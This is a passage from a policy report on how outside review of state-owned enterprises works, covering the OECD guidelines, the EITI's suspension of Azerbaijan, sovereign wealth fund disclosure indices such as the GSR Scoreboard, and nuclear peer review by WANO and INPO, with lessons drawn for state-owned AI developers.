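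| External audit | Have an independent auditor check the financial statements every year, even if a state auditor also does so | An outsider would check the accounts but not the safety tests |
| Objectives | Publish the company's goals, including any mandate from the state, and report whether it met them | The public could see whether the state wanted profit, prestige or something else |
| State aid | Disclose any financial help from the state, including guarantees | Outsiders could judge how far the state protects the developer from losses |
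| Risks | Disclose material risks that the company can foresee, and how it manages them | The developer might have to discuss the severe risks of its models |

The recommendation on risks comes closest to AI safety, but its scope depends on how "material" is defined. In its commentary on sustainability reporting, the OECD notes that many countries define it from the perspective of a reasonable investor, while others also count a company's effects on society. Under the investor definition, a developer could leave out a danger to the public that was unlikely to cost it money.

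The OECD also advises governments to give state enterprises "full operational autonomy" and stay out of their management. This would protect a safety team from a minister who wanted an early launch. But it would also discourage the government from stopping a dangerous launch, and the power to do that is one of the main safety advantages of state ownership. A government could reduce this problem by setting limits in advance, because the OECD expects owners to tell their companies how much risk to take. For example, it could forbid its developer from publishing the weights of any model above a stated danger threshold, and leave the managers to apply the rule.

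The OECD guidelines would cover HUMAIN and Sber, because they apply to companies that a state owns through a holding company or lists on a stock exchange. It is harder to say whether they cover G42. A company also counts as state-owned if the state controls it by other means, such as the power to appoint most of the board, but this has to be judged case by case. The guidelines may not cover TII and MBZUAI at all, because they apply to enterprises with economic activities and generally leave out non-profit work. Abu Dhabi could therefore follow the guidelines fully without changing anything at the two bodies that make Falcon and K2 Think.

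### How far governments follow the guidelines

The guidelines are not legally binding. An OECD working party reviews how countries apply them, and its participants come from the government agencies that own or oversee state enterprises, so these agencies are in effect reviewing each other.

The OECD reported in 2021 that the countries that had adopted the guidelines had made "good progress". Its public summary of that report gives no compliance rate for any recommendation. Another OECD review used evidence from up to 31 jurisdictions to assess whether the guidelines had guided reforms since 2015. In the 2024 revision, the OECD still said that implementation varied considerably between countries.

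In an OECD survey published in 2018, 42% of 347 board members and executives of state enterprises in 34 countries reported corrupt or other irregular practices in their company during the previous three years. The survey shows that misconduct was common even among companies willing to answer the OECD's questions, but it doesn't show whether the OECD's guidelines had reduced it.

The OECD probably has the most influence over a country before it joins. Most countries that volunteer for a review want to adopt the guidelines formally, and countries that want to join the OECD itself have to satisfy its committees. Latvia, for example, abolished the supervisory boards of its state companies in 2009 and brought them back at the largest ones around the time it was negotiating membership. A government that has already joined has much less to lose by ignoring the advice.

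Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar, Oman, Russia and China are not OECD members. Non-members can adopt the guidelines after a review, but the text doesn't show whether any of these six governments has done so. The OECD also finds that stock exchange rules and private shareholders tend to hold state enterprises to higher standards, which would apply to Sber but not yet to HUMAIN.

### How the EITI checks a country

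The EITI began in 2003 as an agreement between governments, companies and campaign groups. Under its basic method, oil, gas and mining companies report what they paid the government, the government reports what it received, and an independent firm looks for differences, which then have to be explained.

State companies have extra requirements, because they can be on both sides of a payment. A country has to disclose:

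- the state's share in every oil, gas and mining project, including shares held through subsidiaries and joint ventures;
- the terms of each share, such as who pays the costs at each stage;
- payments between the state company and the government;
- "quasi-fiscal" spending, which means public spending by a state company outside the national budget, such as building a road or selling fuel below cost.

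The EITI tightened its rules in 2023. All participating companies, including state enterprises, should now publish their anti-corruption policies (EITI 2024). Open Ownership's *2023 EITI Standard* describes a new requirement to request disclosure of any share, however small, owned by a politically exposed person, a term that covers senior officials and often their close relatives. A similar rule for AI developers would help show what stake Sheikh Tahnoon owns in G42.

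Some of the EITI's rules are weaker than they look. Anything "required" counts in a country's assessment. If something is only "expected", the EITI wants the national group to consider it and record its reasons for disclosing it or not. The policy on anti-corruption documents is only "expected".

The national group, made up of the government, companies and campaigners, runs the process in each country. The EITI requires the campaigners to be independent and to participate fully. A state company can publish accurate accounts for years without any effect if nobody is free to question them. The campaigners can also warn the EITI when a government pressures them.

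Every few years the EITI carries out the external check, which it calls validation. Assessors examine whether the country publishes the required information, whether all three sides take part, and what the work has achieved. According to THISDAY's *Nigeria Risks EITI Sanction as Board Declines 12-month Validation Extension Request* (2026), a country now gets a score out of 100. A "poor" score can lead to suspension, and a "very poor" one to removal.

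In 2026, Nigeria asked to delay its EITI assessment by 12 months because an important report would not be ready until October, but the EITI's board refused. Three assessors visited for five days in August, and allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reported that they praised the country's improved disclosure. That account came from a statement by Nigeria's own EITI agency, which shows that a government can publish the first account of its assessment even when it can't choose the date. The statement is therefore weak evidence of how Nigeria did.

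### Azerbaijan's validation, from data to suspension

Azerbaijan was a model member of the EITI. It published the first EITI report in 2005, became the first country to comply fully in 2009, and released its reports on time. Then the government made it harder for campaign groups to register, receive foreign grants and use their bank accounts. The EITI's board ordered an early validation in October 2014, and in April 2015 the board downgraded Azerbaijan from compliant country to candidate.

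Azerbaijan's next validation began on 1 July 2016. Three EITI staff spent a week there interviewing officials, companies and campaigners, and also reviewed the published data. They then graded the country on each requirement, from "no progress" to "satisfactory" or better.

Sustainable Development Strategies Group, an American non-profit, reviewed the work of the EITI's staff as independent validator. It explains in *Validation of Azerbaijan* (2016) that the deadline left it no time to conduct its own interviews. It still lowered the staff's grade for civil society from "meaningful" to "inadequate" progress, and five other grades, including those for data quality and public debate, from "satisfactory" to "meaningful".

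The evidence for the lower civil society grade came mostly from the staff's own interviews. Three members of the campaigners' coalition were living abroad because they feared arrest. Over two years, border officials had put at least 22 members through special checks and questioning. The staff had collected these facts but graded the country more generously, so the second reader made a difference without finding new evidence.

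The board decided the result on 26 October 2016. EITI's *Board decision on the Validation of Azerbaijan* (2016) records that it disagreed with the validator on three requirements, though not on civil society. It let Azerbaijan remain a candidate but ordered eight corrective actions. The most urgent was for the government to abolish three rules before the board's next meeting:

1. Campaign groups had to obtain a fresh extract from the state register every two years.
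2. They had to register each grant with the justice ministry.
3. Foreign donors had to register each grant too, and get an official opinion on its purpose.

Two of the other corrective actions concerned state companies. The board gave Azerbaijan until July 2017 to disclose both the state's full interest in every oil, gas and mining project and any quasi-fiscal spending by state companies.

In January 2017 the government simplified the rules on grants, giving groups 30 days instead of 15 to apply for registration and requiring fewer documents. But groups still needed the extract, and EITI's *Azerbaijan* (2017), the staff's assessment of the changes, quotes a campaigner who had applied for it seven times in 2014 without success. The staff concluded that the government had not met the condition, and a committee of the board recommended suspension.

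The board agreed at its meeting in Bogotá on 8 and 9 March 2017. EITI's *Decision on the suspension of Azerbaijan* (2017) gives the unfinished reforms on civil society as the reason. Azerbaijan left the EITI the next day. Nearly two and a half years had passed since the board first ordered an early validation.

The EITI suspended Azerbaijan for how it treated campaigners, not for hiding money. Azerbaijan's financial disclosures were good in many respects, and an assessment based only on published data might have rated it highly. Azerbaijan left in March over the dispute, so the EITI never carried out the July check on its state companies, and scrutiny of the oil company ended too.

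The check was cheap. The EITI expected the July validation to cost about $25,000, including staff time, travel and the independent validator.

### Did published data change conduct?

The EITI clearly increased disclosure. Azerbaijan produced 20 sets of reconciled accounts covering 2003 to 2015. For the 2014 report, the independent administrator compiled the country's first public register of active oil and gas agreements. Azerbaijan also chose to publish five contracts in full.

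Changes in conduct are much harder to find there. The validator's report quotes the staff's finding that the EITI reports "do not appear to have played any significant role" in government reforms. The EITI reports had also done little to start a national debate about how the government spent its oil money. Interviewees did credit the EITI with building trust and improving technical knowledge of the industry, but few people outside the process knew about it.

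An audit can expose a problem at a state company without correcting it, as happened in Nigeria. The country's EITI agency reported that the national oil company had received about $12.9 billion in dividends from a gas business between 2005 and 2013 and could not show that it had passed the money on to the government. Nigerians would probably not have learned the full amount without the audits, but later audits reported the same problem.

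Researchers who compare countries disagree about whether the EITI reduces corruption. Sovacool, Walter, Van de Graaf and Andrews (2016) tracked corruption, the rule of law, economic growth and other outcomes from 1996 to 2014 in the first 16 countries to comply fully with the EITI. On most measures, these countries did no better after joining than before, and no better than other countries.

Papyrakis, Rieger and Gilberthorpe (2017) also used data on countries over time but reached a more favourable result. Corruption tends to get worse in countries with large mineral resources, and they found that EITI membership gave some protection against this. The two findings are compatible if corruption stayed about the same in member countries while it got worse in similar non-members.

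Neither study can show what the EITI caused. Countries choose whether to join, and a government that joins may already be planning reforms. The usual measures of corruption also rely on perceptions of a whole country, so they could miss an improvement in a single industry. Rustad, Le Billon and Lujala (2017) reviewed earlier evaluations and found that the EITI had done well at establishing itself as a standard but less well at improving people's lives.

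Governments may have joined the EITI mainly for the rewards. David-Barrett and Okamura (2016) found that countries received more foreign aid as they advanced through its stages. This helps explain why poor countries accepted an intrusive check, but aid wouldn't persuade Saudi Arabia or the UAE to do the same. None of the main owners of AI developers appears to have implemented the EITI, although several are major oil producers.

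### What leaving cost Azerbaijan and the United States

In the Government of Azerbaijan's *Statement on future of EITI in Azerbaijan* (2017), Shahmar Movsumov called the suspension unfair and argued that the EITI had moved far from its original purpose. He promised that the country would keep disclosing its oil revenues. Movsumov ran the state oil fund and also chaired the national EITI group, according to CESD, a research centre in Baku. He therefore led a group that was meant to scrutinise institutions including his own.

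Human Rights Watch (2017) saw Azerbaijan's exit as proof that its government had never been committed to open debate, and noted that the country had jailed a well-known journalist that same month.

When Azerbaijan left the EITI, two international lenders were considering up to €4.5 billion in loans for pipelines that would carry its gas to Turkey and Europe. bne IntelliNews reported that the exit put this financing at risk, but the president of one major lender, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, told an interviewer that the bank was going ahead. He also criticized the EITI's decision and said that many people were worried about its criteria, according to the Azerbaijani news agency APA.

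The bank approved a $500 million loan for one of the pipelines in October 2017, and the European Investment Bank approved €1.5 billion for another in February 2018. Europe wanted an alternative to Russian gas, which evidently mattered more to the lenders than Azerbaijan's treatment of campaigners. The exit may have had smaller effects, such as slower negotiations or worse terms, but it didn't stop the project.

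The United States began implementing the EITI in 2014 and left on 2 November 2017, before its first validation. In its withdrawal letter, the government argued that the EITI's rules did not take full account of American law. WGBH (2017) reported that officials had earlier named trade secrets and tax law as obstacles. The withdrawal also fitted a wider change of policy. The Natural Resource Governance Institute's *Statement on U.S. Government Withdrawal from EITI* points out that nine months earlier, Congress and the president had reversed a rule requiring companies to disclose their payments to governments.

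The EITI's chair, Fredrik Reinfeldt, called the American decision a "disappointing, backwards step" (EITI 2017). Beyond such criticism, the government faced almost no consequences. It went on supporting the EITI in other countries, and investors had no reason to doubt that they could get information about American oil companies. Interior department staff maintained a public website with data on the country's natural resources. The decision mainly hurt Americans who wanted to know what each company paid. According to the Center for Global Development's *US Backs Away from Its Commitment to Extractive Industry Transparency* (2017), it would leave the country further behind on corporate transparency.

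Governments are still leaving the EITI. Burkina Faso, whose military government has taken several gold mines into state ownership, withdrew on 3 December 2026. *Industries extractives : Le Burkina Faso justifie son retrait de l’Initiative ITIE* (Levalois, 2026) reports that the finance minister accused the EITI of drifting from its mission since 2023 and of making unfounded allegations about the country's 2023 report. Azerbaijan had made almost the same complaint about the EITI's mission.

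Burkina Faso is replacing the EITI with its own transparency office. Mining companies will also face a new national investigation system, according to *Burkina Faso : Ibrahim Traoré met en place un nouvel outil* (Amoussou, 2026). The government can use this system to monitor the companies, but its own conduct will be harder for outsiders to check.

### How the codes compare with self-assessment

The Santiago Principles are the natural comparison because they rely on self-assessment.

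| | Santiago Principles | OECD guidelines | EITI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks? | The fund itself | Officials from other governments, in occasional reviews | EITI staff, joined in 2016 by an independent validator |
| Who sits at the table? | Sovereign wealth funds | Governments, which consult business groups and trade unions | Governments, companies and campaigners |
| What sanction exists? | None in practice | None for a country that has already joined | Suspension or removal |
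| What happens on exit? | Little, if the fund already has a good reputation | No formal penalty | The country loses its status and the outside check ends |

The EITI has an advantage over the other two codes because it combines an outside check with a place for campaigners. Azerbaijan's officials told the assessors that they very rarely refused a group its registration extract, but campaigners gave examples of repeated refusals. The assessors could compare the two accounts, whereas a sovereign fund's self-assessment contains only the fund's account.

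This would be hard to copy for AI developers in countries where campaigners risk prison. Saudi Arabia, for example, could hardly fill the campaigners' seats with people independent of the government. Foreign researchers might fill them instead, but they would know less about what happens inside the developer and would need permission to enter the country.

The EITI's sanction also works only on a government that wants to stay in the initiative and can respond. The board suspended Ethiopia in July 2022 for missing a reporting deadline, but the suspension didn't restart the disclosures. Ethiopia's national group never met again, the national office closed, and in 2025 the board stopped trying to assess the country, according to EITI's *The Board agreed to remove Ethiopia from the Validation schedule* (2025). Civil conflict was part of the reason, so the case is weak evidence of how a stable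 government would react.

The EITI board has options short of suspending a country. It recently placed Tanzania and Madagascar under "enhanced scrutiny", according to an EITI list of decisions. It also sometimes decides against suspension when campaigners think a country should be suspended. In Publish What You Pay's *Statement by the Civil Society Constituency of the EITI Board*, the board's civil society members objected that it had recognised serious restrictions on campaigners in the Philippines but had not suspended the country. They warned that other governments would ask for the same treatment.

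The board has a reason to hesitate before enforcing its rules, because members can leave. When the EITI enforced a rule against Azerbaijan, the country withdrew within a day. The forum that runs the Santiago Principles can keep a fund like Libya's as a member for years because it requires so little of the fund.

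## What do disclosure indices measure?

A disclosure index scores or ranks organisations by how much they publish about a set list of items. Its makers don't need an organisation's permission, so a government can't leave an index as Azerbaijan left the EITI, a voluntary code. The makers can therefore publish an embarrassing result without losing a member.

Three indices have scored sovereign wealth funds. They are useful records of what a fund has published but poor guides to how it behaves. In 2025, PIF, the Saudi fund that owns most of HUMAIN, got a perfect score on one of these indices, which did not cover AI safety.

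### How the three indices work

Edwin Truman built his scoreboard at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a think tank in Washington. It has 33 items in four groups: a fund's structure, governance, transparency and behaviour (such as borrowing). A fund can earn part of a point on an item, so even a vague policy can raise its score.

Carl Linaburg and Michael Maduell devised a simpler index in 2008 at the Sovereign Wealth Fund Institute, a private company that sells data about funds. It has ten items worth one point each. Some are demanding, such as publishing audited annual reports and the percentage the fund owns of each company. Others are trivial, such as the fund running its own website or giving its office address and contact details.

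In 2020, the research company Global SWF launched the Governance, Sustainability and Resilience (GSR) Scoreboard. Every July, the company scores the 100 largest sovereign wealth funds and the 100 largest public pension funds.

| | Truman's scoreboard | Linaburg-Maduell index | GSR Scoreboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 33 | 10 | 25 |
| Scoring rule | Up to one point each, in quarters, converted to a percentage | One point each, for a score out of 10 | Yes or no, with equal weight, converted to a percentage |
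| Data | Public information | Public information | Public information |
| Maker | A think tank | A private data company | A private data and consulting company |
| Main funding | Donations and an endowment | Sales of data and other services | Sales of data, consulting, courses and events |
| Status | Last edition 2019 | Still online, but the date of the scores is unclear | New edition every July |

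The notes on the status of the two older indices come from Global SWF's *2025 GSR Scoreboard* (2025), which competes with them. If the notes are right, outsiders who want a recent score for a sovereign fund depend largely on one company.

Funds don't pay Global SWF for their scores. But 45 of the 200 funds it scored in 2025 had subscribed to its data or sent staff to its courses, and it sells consulting that compares a fund with its peers. Global SWF discloses most of these ties and says it treats all funds equally. There is no public evidence that clients get better scores, but the company has a commercial reason not to offend them.

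### How PIF reached 100%

The GSR Scoreboard has 25 items of equal weight, so each is worth 100 ÷ 25 = 4 percentage points.

| Part | What Global SWF looked for in 2025 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (10 items) | A stated mission; rules for deposits and withdrawals; a clear governance structure; data on how the fund operates; a process for choosing outside managers; published audited accounts; an investment strategy; details of holdings; total assets; the latest annual return | 40 points |
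| Sustainability (10 items) | Attention to climate and similar risks; a sustainability team; support for UN goals; a policy on excluding or engaging with companies; investment in emerging markets or new managers; a net-zero target; an economic or social mission; use of a reporting framework; an annual sustainability report; figures on results | 40 points |
| Resilience (5 items) | Limits on withdrawals; a risk management policy; a planned mix of assets; a team for crises or operational risk; good prospects of long-term survival | 20 points |

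PIF met 24 of the 25 items in 2024, for a score of 96%. It then started publishing annual updates on environmental, social and governance matters, which raised its score to 100%. Nigeria's fund reached 100% the same year by committing to a net-zero target, and two pension funds did so by disclosing more about how they were organised.

Giving every item the same weight makes the total score hard to interpret. Publishing audited accounts earns four points, and so does investing in emerging markets, which a fund from an emerging economy can do by investing at home. A fund that failed every governance item could still score 60%, about the average for all 200 funds.

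PIF was one of nine funds with a perfect score on Global SWF's index in 2025. It comes first in Global SWF's table only because the table lists tied funds by size, but Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Sovereign Fund Tops Global Governance, Sustainability Ranking* called it the top sovereign wealth fund in the world. Arab News' *PIF earns perfect score on Global SWF Index* (2025) mentioned the tie but described all nine as sovereign wealth funds, although four manage pensions.

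PIF had already presented its second place in 2024 as a sign of "best-in-class practices" in areas including ethics. Global SWF is more careful, warning in the web version of its 2025 report that ticking boxes does not make a fund "more trustworthy, stable, or successful".

### What the items leave out

None of the 25 items covers AI safety or the conduct of the companies a fund controls. A fund could own a developer that had never tested a model for dangerous capabilities and still score 100%. PIF launched HUMAIN in May 2025, while Global SWF was taking comments on its draft scores, so HUMAIN was too new to have much of a record, but a longer record would not have changed PIF's score.

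The closest items cover risk management and crisis teams, but they concern the fund's own investments and operations. A fund could pass both by explaining how it limits its losses and keeps its offices running in an emergency.

Global SWF never set out to grade AI developers, so this gap isn't a mistake on its part, but no other index fills it. The AI Safety Index grades developers on safety but covers no state-owned ones.

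The 2026 edition takes AI into account only by rewarding its use. Global SWF (2026) changed one of the 25 items to reflect funds' "adoption of and/or investment in AI" and found that two-thirds of the funds already did one or the other. A fund that owns an AI developer should therefore find it easier to earn that item's four points, regardless of how the developer handles safety.

### Why PIF lost its perfect score

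Nine funds again scored 100% in July 2026, but Norway's fund and Australia's Future Fund had replaced PIF and Ireland's strategic fund. USSA International (2026), which promotes PIF in the United States, posted that PIF had ranked joint first among Middle Eastern sovereign funds. Since no Middle Eastern fund scored 100%, PIF scored 96% at most.

Global SWF hasn't explained in its public announcements what PIF missed. PIF most likely missed it because the questions changed. Besides the AI item, Global SWF revised two others to reflect carbon emission statements and financial performance relative to other investors. PIF almost certainly passed the AI item because it owns most of HUMAIN, so it may have failed one of the other two or lost a point that it used to get.

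The evidence for financial performance as the reason is weak. Arab News' *Public Investment Fund revenue rises 9% to $120bn* (2026) reports that PIF had returned 5.8% a year since 2017. By comparison, Global SWF calculated that a portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds returned 7.5% a year from 2015 to 2024. But the periods differ, and PIF's figure came out in August, after the scoreboard.

Outsiders who don't pay can't easily find out why a fund's score in a transparency index has changed. Global SWF's answers on each item would explain the change, and in 2025 it published a table of them for every fund. But it offers the full 2026 report only to subscribers, and other readers get a summary.

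### Do the indices agree?

An index is reliable if different people measuring the same thing get similar results. One check is whether funds that score well on one index also score well on another. The correlation between the two sets of scores measures this. It is 1 if they rise together in a perfectly straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one set that the other can account for.

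The GSR scores correlate at 0.75 with Truman's scores and at 0.69 with the Linaburg-Maduell index. Truman's scores therefore account for about 56% of the variation in the GSR scores, and the Linaburg-Maduell scores for about 48%. The indices agree fairly well given their different items and dates, but they could still differ widely on particular funds.

| Fund | Truman's scoreboard, 2015 | GSR Scoreboard, 2025 |
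|---|---|---|
| Norway | 98% | 92% |
| Chile (two funds, which the GSR combines) | 91% and 88% | 52% |
| Nigeria | 76% | 100% |
| Mubadala, Abu Dhabi | 68% | 92% |
| Angola | 67% | 64% |
| ADIA, Abu Dhabi | 58% | 56% |
| Libya | 23% | 84% |

Some of the differences reflect real change over ten years. Libya's fund, for example, had not completed a self-assessment in 2015 but has since published one. Chile's low GSR score probably has more to do with the choice of items. Its funds exist partly to support the budget in bad years, and Global SWF finds that such funds meet an average of only 1.2 of the ten sustainability items. Truman's scoreboard gives much less weight to sustainability.

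Agreement between the indices is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all three rely on public documents. A fund that published excellent reports but behaved badly could score well on all three.

### Do high scores go with good conduct?

An index is valid if its scores track what people want to know about. Global SWF has published several comparisons that help test whether they do.

| GSR score compared with | Correlation | Share of variation accounted for |
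|---|---|---|
| The country's score for low perceived corruption | 0.54 | 29% |
| The country's credit rating | 0.52 | 27% |
| The country's score for political rights and civil liberties | 0.42 | 18% |
| The fund's returns over ten years | 0.38 | 14% |

Countries with less corruption and better credit tend to have funds with higher scores. But the governance items correlate less strongly with low corruption (0.43) than the sustainability items do (0.52). If the governance items measured honest management well, one would expect the reverse. Rich countries may simply have more funds that can afford sustainability staff and reports.

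The link with returns is weaker still. When Global SWF compares funds within a single region, the correlation shrinks in most regions, to 0.11 in North America and 0.24 in both Europe and Asia. Much of the overall correlation may therefore come from differences between regions. Global SWF also estimated returns for funds that don't report them, which often have low scores.

Some countries with poor records on corruption and freedom have funds with very high scores. Libya's fund scored 84%, more than the average for the funds of Germany or Britain, although Libya got only 18 out of 100 for low corruption and 9 out of 100 for freedom. Azerbaijan's oil fund scored 92%, the same as Norway's, although Azerbaijan got only 23 for low corruption and 7 for freedom.

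A fund can be better run than its country, so these cases don't prove the scores are wrong. Scores also vary widely between funds with the same owner, in Saudi Arabia as in Abu Dhabi. Three other Saudi state investors scored 52%, 28% and 16% in 2025, which brought the country's average down to 49%.

PIF's own record is stronger evidence. In November 2024, after Global SWF had scored PIF at 96% and before it gave the fund 100%, Human Rights Watch accused PIF of contributing to serious abuses, including forced evictions for building projects that the fund supports. The group also reported that the planes that took Jamal Khashoggi's killers to Istanbul in 2018 belonged to a company that the state had transferred to PIF. Global SWF had no item under which such findings could lower the score.

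The items also don't cover political influence over investments. *Sovereign Wealth Funds and Foreign Policy* (Roll, 2026) examines how Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar use their funds to gain power abroad. The five funds in the study scored from 56% to 100% on the GSR Scoreboard in 2025.

Even an index item that seems to check conduct, such as an external audit, can miss serious wrongdoing. KPMG and later Deloitte approved the accounts of 1MDB, a Malaysian state fund, during years when insiders were stealing from it. American prosecutors put the total theft at about $4.5 billion.

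A credit rating, a different kind of outside judgement, doesn't fill this gap. Arab News' *PIF secures inaugural S&P ‘A+’ credit rating with stable outlook* (2026) reported PIF's first rating from the agency S&P in November. A+, the fifth-highest grade, means S&P expects PIF to repay its debts, which PIF could do even if HUMAIN were careless about safety.

### Can funds game the score?

A fund games an index if it raises its score without improving what the index is meant to measure. The GSR Scoreboard makes this fairly easy, because a fund can meet many items by publishing a document or making a promise.

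On the net-zero item, for example, PIF's promise to reach net-zero emissions by 2050 earns as many points as a year of audited accounts. But PIF also owns shares in the oil company Aramco, and nobody can check for decades whether it has kept its promise. Canada's largest pension manager, CPP, lost the same four points in 2025 by dropping its net-zero target, although it said it would keep cutting emissions.

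Oman's fund gained 36 points in a year by meeting nine more items. It hired sustainability staff, published new figures and committed to net zero. Hiring staff is a real change, so the fund wasn't simply gaming the index. Still, it is hard to believe that its management improved by more than a third in 12 months.

A fund can also raise its score by talking to the scorers. Global SWF sends out draft scores each May and gives funds five weeks to comment. By 2025 it had discussed individual points with 57 funds, some of which raised their scores by sending links to documents it had missed. Singapore's GIC and Kuwait's main fund, which choose not to discuss their scores, received 64% and 40%.

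Discussions with the funds are useful because correcting an omission makes a score more accurate. But they favour funds with staff to spare, so two equally open funds could get different scores because only one replied.

### Did scoring change what funds do?

Many funds care about their scores. Global SWF's *2025 GSR Scoreboard "perfect scorers" announced as consultation period concludes* (2025) describes "a high degree of competition and ambition" among them and claims that more than 100 had engaged with the exercise. The full report, published two weeks later, shows 90 that had engaged or at least acknowledged their scores. By either count, about half of the 200 funds responded to Global SWF, a company with no power over them.

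Of the 200 funds, 127 scored higher in 2025 than when Global SWF first assessed them, 58 scored the same and 15 scored lower. PIF, which met seven items and scored 28% in 2020, made one of the largest gains. TRENDS MENA's *PIF, ADQ show highest improvement in GSWF sustainability rankings* reported that PIF and several other Gulf funds had embraced the scoreboard and used it to improve their practices.

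But PIF had other reasons to publish more. It got its first credit ratings and sold its first green bonds in 2022, so, like Mubadala, it had lenders to satisfy. By 2023 its score had reached 92%. Nobody has compared PIF with a similar fund that Global SWF did not score, so we don't know how much of the rise the scoreboard caused.

The average for all funds has hardly moved. It was 59% in 2022.

| Year | PIF | Average of all funds | Change to the items |
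|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 92% | 63% | |
| 2024 | 96% | 61% | Three new sustainability items |
| 2025 | 100% | 61% | None |
| 2026 | 96% at most | 60% | Three items modified |

The flat average understates progress, because Global SWF has made the test harder. Global SWF describes the 2026 average of 60% as a slight increase on a like-for-like basis, so the 2025 average would have been below 60% under the new questions. New funds also lower the average. Indonesia's Danantara, for example, entered in 2025 with a score of 4%.

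Sovereign wealth funds' average total score stayed at 53% between 2024 and 2025, but the funds became less open. The average number of governance items they met fell from 7.0 to 6.8 out of ten, while their sustainability score rose from 4.0 to 4.3. Global SWF attributes the fall in governance scores to funds that had become more secretive and more focused on investing at home.

Some of the funds that had welcomed the scoreboard in 2023 later disclosed less. Qatar's fund stopped publishing its organisational chart. Bahrain's Mumtalakat had not made its financial reports available for several years. Mubadala stopped reporting its one-year return in 2024 and still scored 92%, because the omission lowered its score by only four points.

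Scoring seems to have encouraged some funds to publish more, especially where publishing was easy. It didn't stop others from withdrawing information when they had a reason to, and there is little evidence that it changed how any fund treated the companies it owned.

### Do markets reward openness?

A fund might have a stronger reason to be open if investors responded to its openness. Economists have tested this by comparing the change in a company's share price when a sovereign fund buys in with the change they would have expected from movements in the wider market.

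*Friends or Foes?* (Kotter and Lel, 2011) found that share prices rose on average when sovereign funds announced an investment, and that a fund's transparency affected how much value the investment added. Other shareholders seem to worry less about a state investor when they know more about it.

*The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson, 2015) found that companies' share prices rose less when sovereign wealth funds bought in than when comparable private investors did. The gap was larger when the fund took a board seat, or when a fund under strict government control bought a bigger stake. This suggests that investors also care about political interference, which better reporting might not prevent.

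The most open funds mostly belong to rich democracies, so it is hard to separate the effect of openness from that of the owner's reputation. The studies also measure what shareholders expect to earn, not how safely a company operates.

### Why index makers rely on public data

Global SWF defends its method as independent, quantifiable and objective. It scores every fund on the same 25 items, and a fund can't gain points through private assurances. If a fund says it publishes audited accounts, anyone can look for them. Unlike the unscored self-assessments under the Santiago Principles, the scores let outsiders quickly see which funds publish less.

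The method works best for simple facts, such as whether a fund has disclosed its total assets. It is less objective where scorers must decide whether a process is "robust" or whether a fund is likely to survive in the long term. Global SWF acknowledges that the survival item involves some judgement, and only about a third of funds pass it.

Relying on public data also limits what an index of AI developers could show. Such an index could reliably record that a developer had published no test results by a certain date, but not whether the developer had tested its models in private.

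## Has outside review worked for state-run nuclear plants and airlines?

The codes for sovereign funds and state companies deal mostly with money and governance, so a government can follow them and still run a dangerous operation. Reviewers in nuclear power and aviation, where governments own many of the operators, examine safety. Nuclear operators inspect each other's plants and keep the results private. Aviation officials audit foreign regulators, publish scores and can bar a country's airlines from their markets.

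### How nuclear operators review each other

Nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, three years after the explosion at Chernobyl. *Safety seven years on*, by Prozesky, WANO's chief executive at the time, put its membership in about 2018 at more than 130 companies with over 460 reactors. Members include state companies from Russia, China and France as well as private utilities.

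WANO began with a pilot programme of voluntary reviews in 1991, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. A review now usually goes like this:

1. WANO puts together a team of experienced staff from other operators, many of them foreign.
2. The team spends two or three weeks at the plant, where it watches people work, inspects equipment and interviews staff. It compares what it finds with WANO's written standards.
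3. The team discusses its findings with the managers, who can correct mistakes.
4. WANO gives the operator a confidential report on the plant's strengths and the areas it should improve.
5. The operator makes the improvements, and reviewers return to check on them.

WANO schedules a review every four years, with a follow-up after two, according to its *Peer Review*. It also gives each plant a confidential numerical rating that compares its safety with the rest of the industry's (Nuclear Plant Journal, 2018). A separate team reviews the company's head office every six years. A similar review of a state-owned AI developer would have to include the officials above it, because they control the budget and may be the ones pressing for an early release.

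WANO reviews new reactors before they start. It carried out the first of these reviews in 2004 at two state-run Ukrainian plants, Khmelnitski and Rovno. Abu Dhabi's state nuclear company had one before it started its first reactor in 2020. Abu Dhabi's government, which also owns the AI developer TII, has therefore already let foreign reviewers into another sensitive industry.

### Should the results be secret?

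An engineer is more likely to admit a mistake to a visitor from another plant if the review is secret and no journalist or prosecutor will read about it. A state company has another reason to want secrecy, because a critical public report could embarrass a minister, who might then refuse the next visit.

But secrecy also keeps people who live near a plant from finding out whether it got the lowest rating. Even the database of pre-startup reviews is closed to non-members, according to WANO's *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025). If an operator ignores its report, the public doesn't know to complain.

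American utilities set up their own review body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Joseph Rees's book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes how it privately criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the managers to change much. In March 1987 the government regulator shut the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a scathing letter, and the top executives left. INPO had recognised the problem early, but the company did not act until the regulator shut the plant.

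The International Atomic Energy Agency offers a compromise. It reviews plants when a government invites it, and its reports normally become public after 90 days unless the government objects, which outsiders can at least notice.

There is little evidence on how much peer review improves safety. *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* (Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, 2003) suggested refinements to the process but did not measure its effect on accidents. Rees gives INPO much of the credit for safer American plants in the 1980s, but the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Every American nuclear utility had joined INPO, so researchers had no similar group of non-members to compare them with. WANO presents the same problem because practically every commercial operator belongs to it.

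### Tokyo Electric before and after Fukushima

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) was a private company and a WANO member when a tsunami wrecked its Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. It had already reformed itself twice. Eco-Business' *TEPCO established in-house groups for nuclear reform* describes how the company improved its safety management and set up an outside advisory committee after a pump failed at a nearby plant in 1989. TEPCO also strengthened its audits after the public learned in 2002 that it had falsified records of faults at its reactors. A contractor's former inspector had exposed the falsification by writing to the government.

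In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi could reach more than 15 metres, but the plant's defences assumed less than six. The company asked for more studies instead of building a higher wall, and three reactors melted down after a tsunami struck. WANO's reports are secret, so the public can't check whether its reviewers ever warned about flooding. They may well not have, because the reviews then focused on how staff ran a plant, not on its design.

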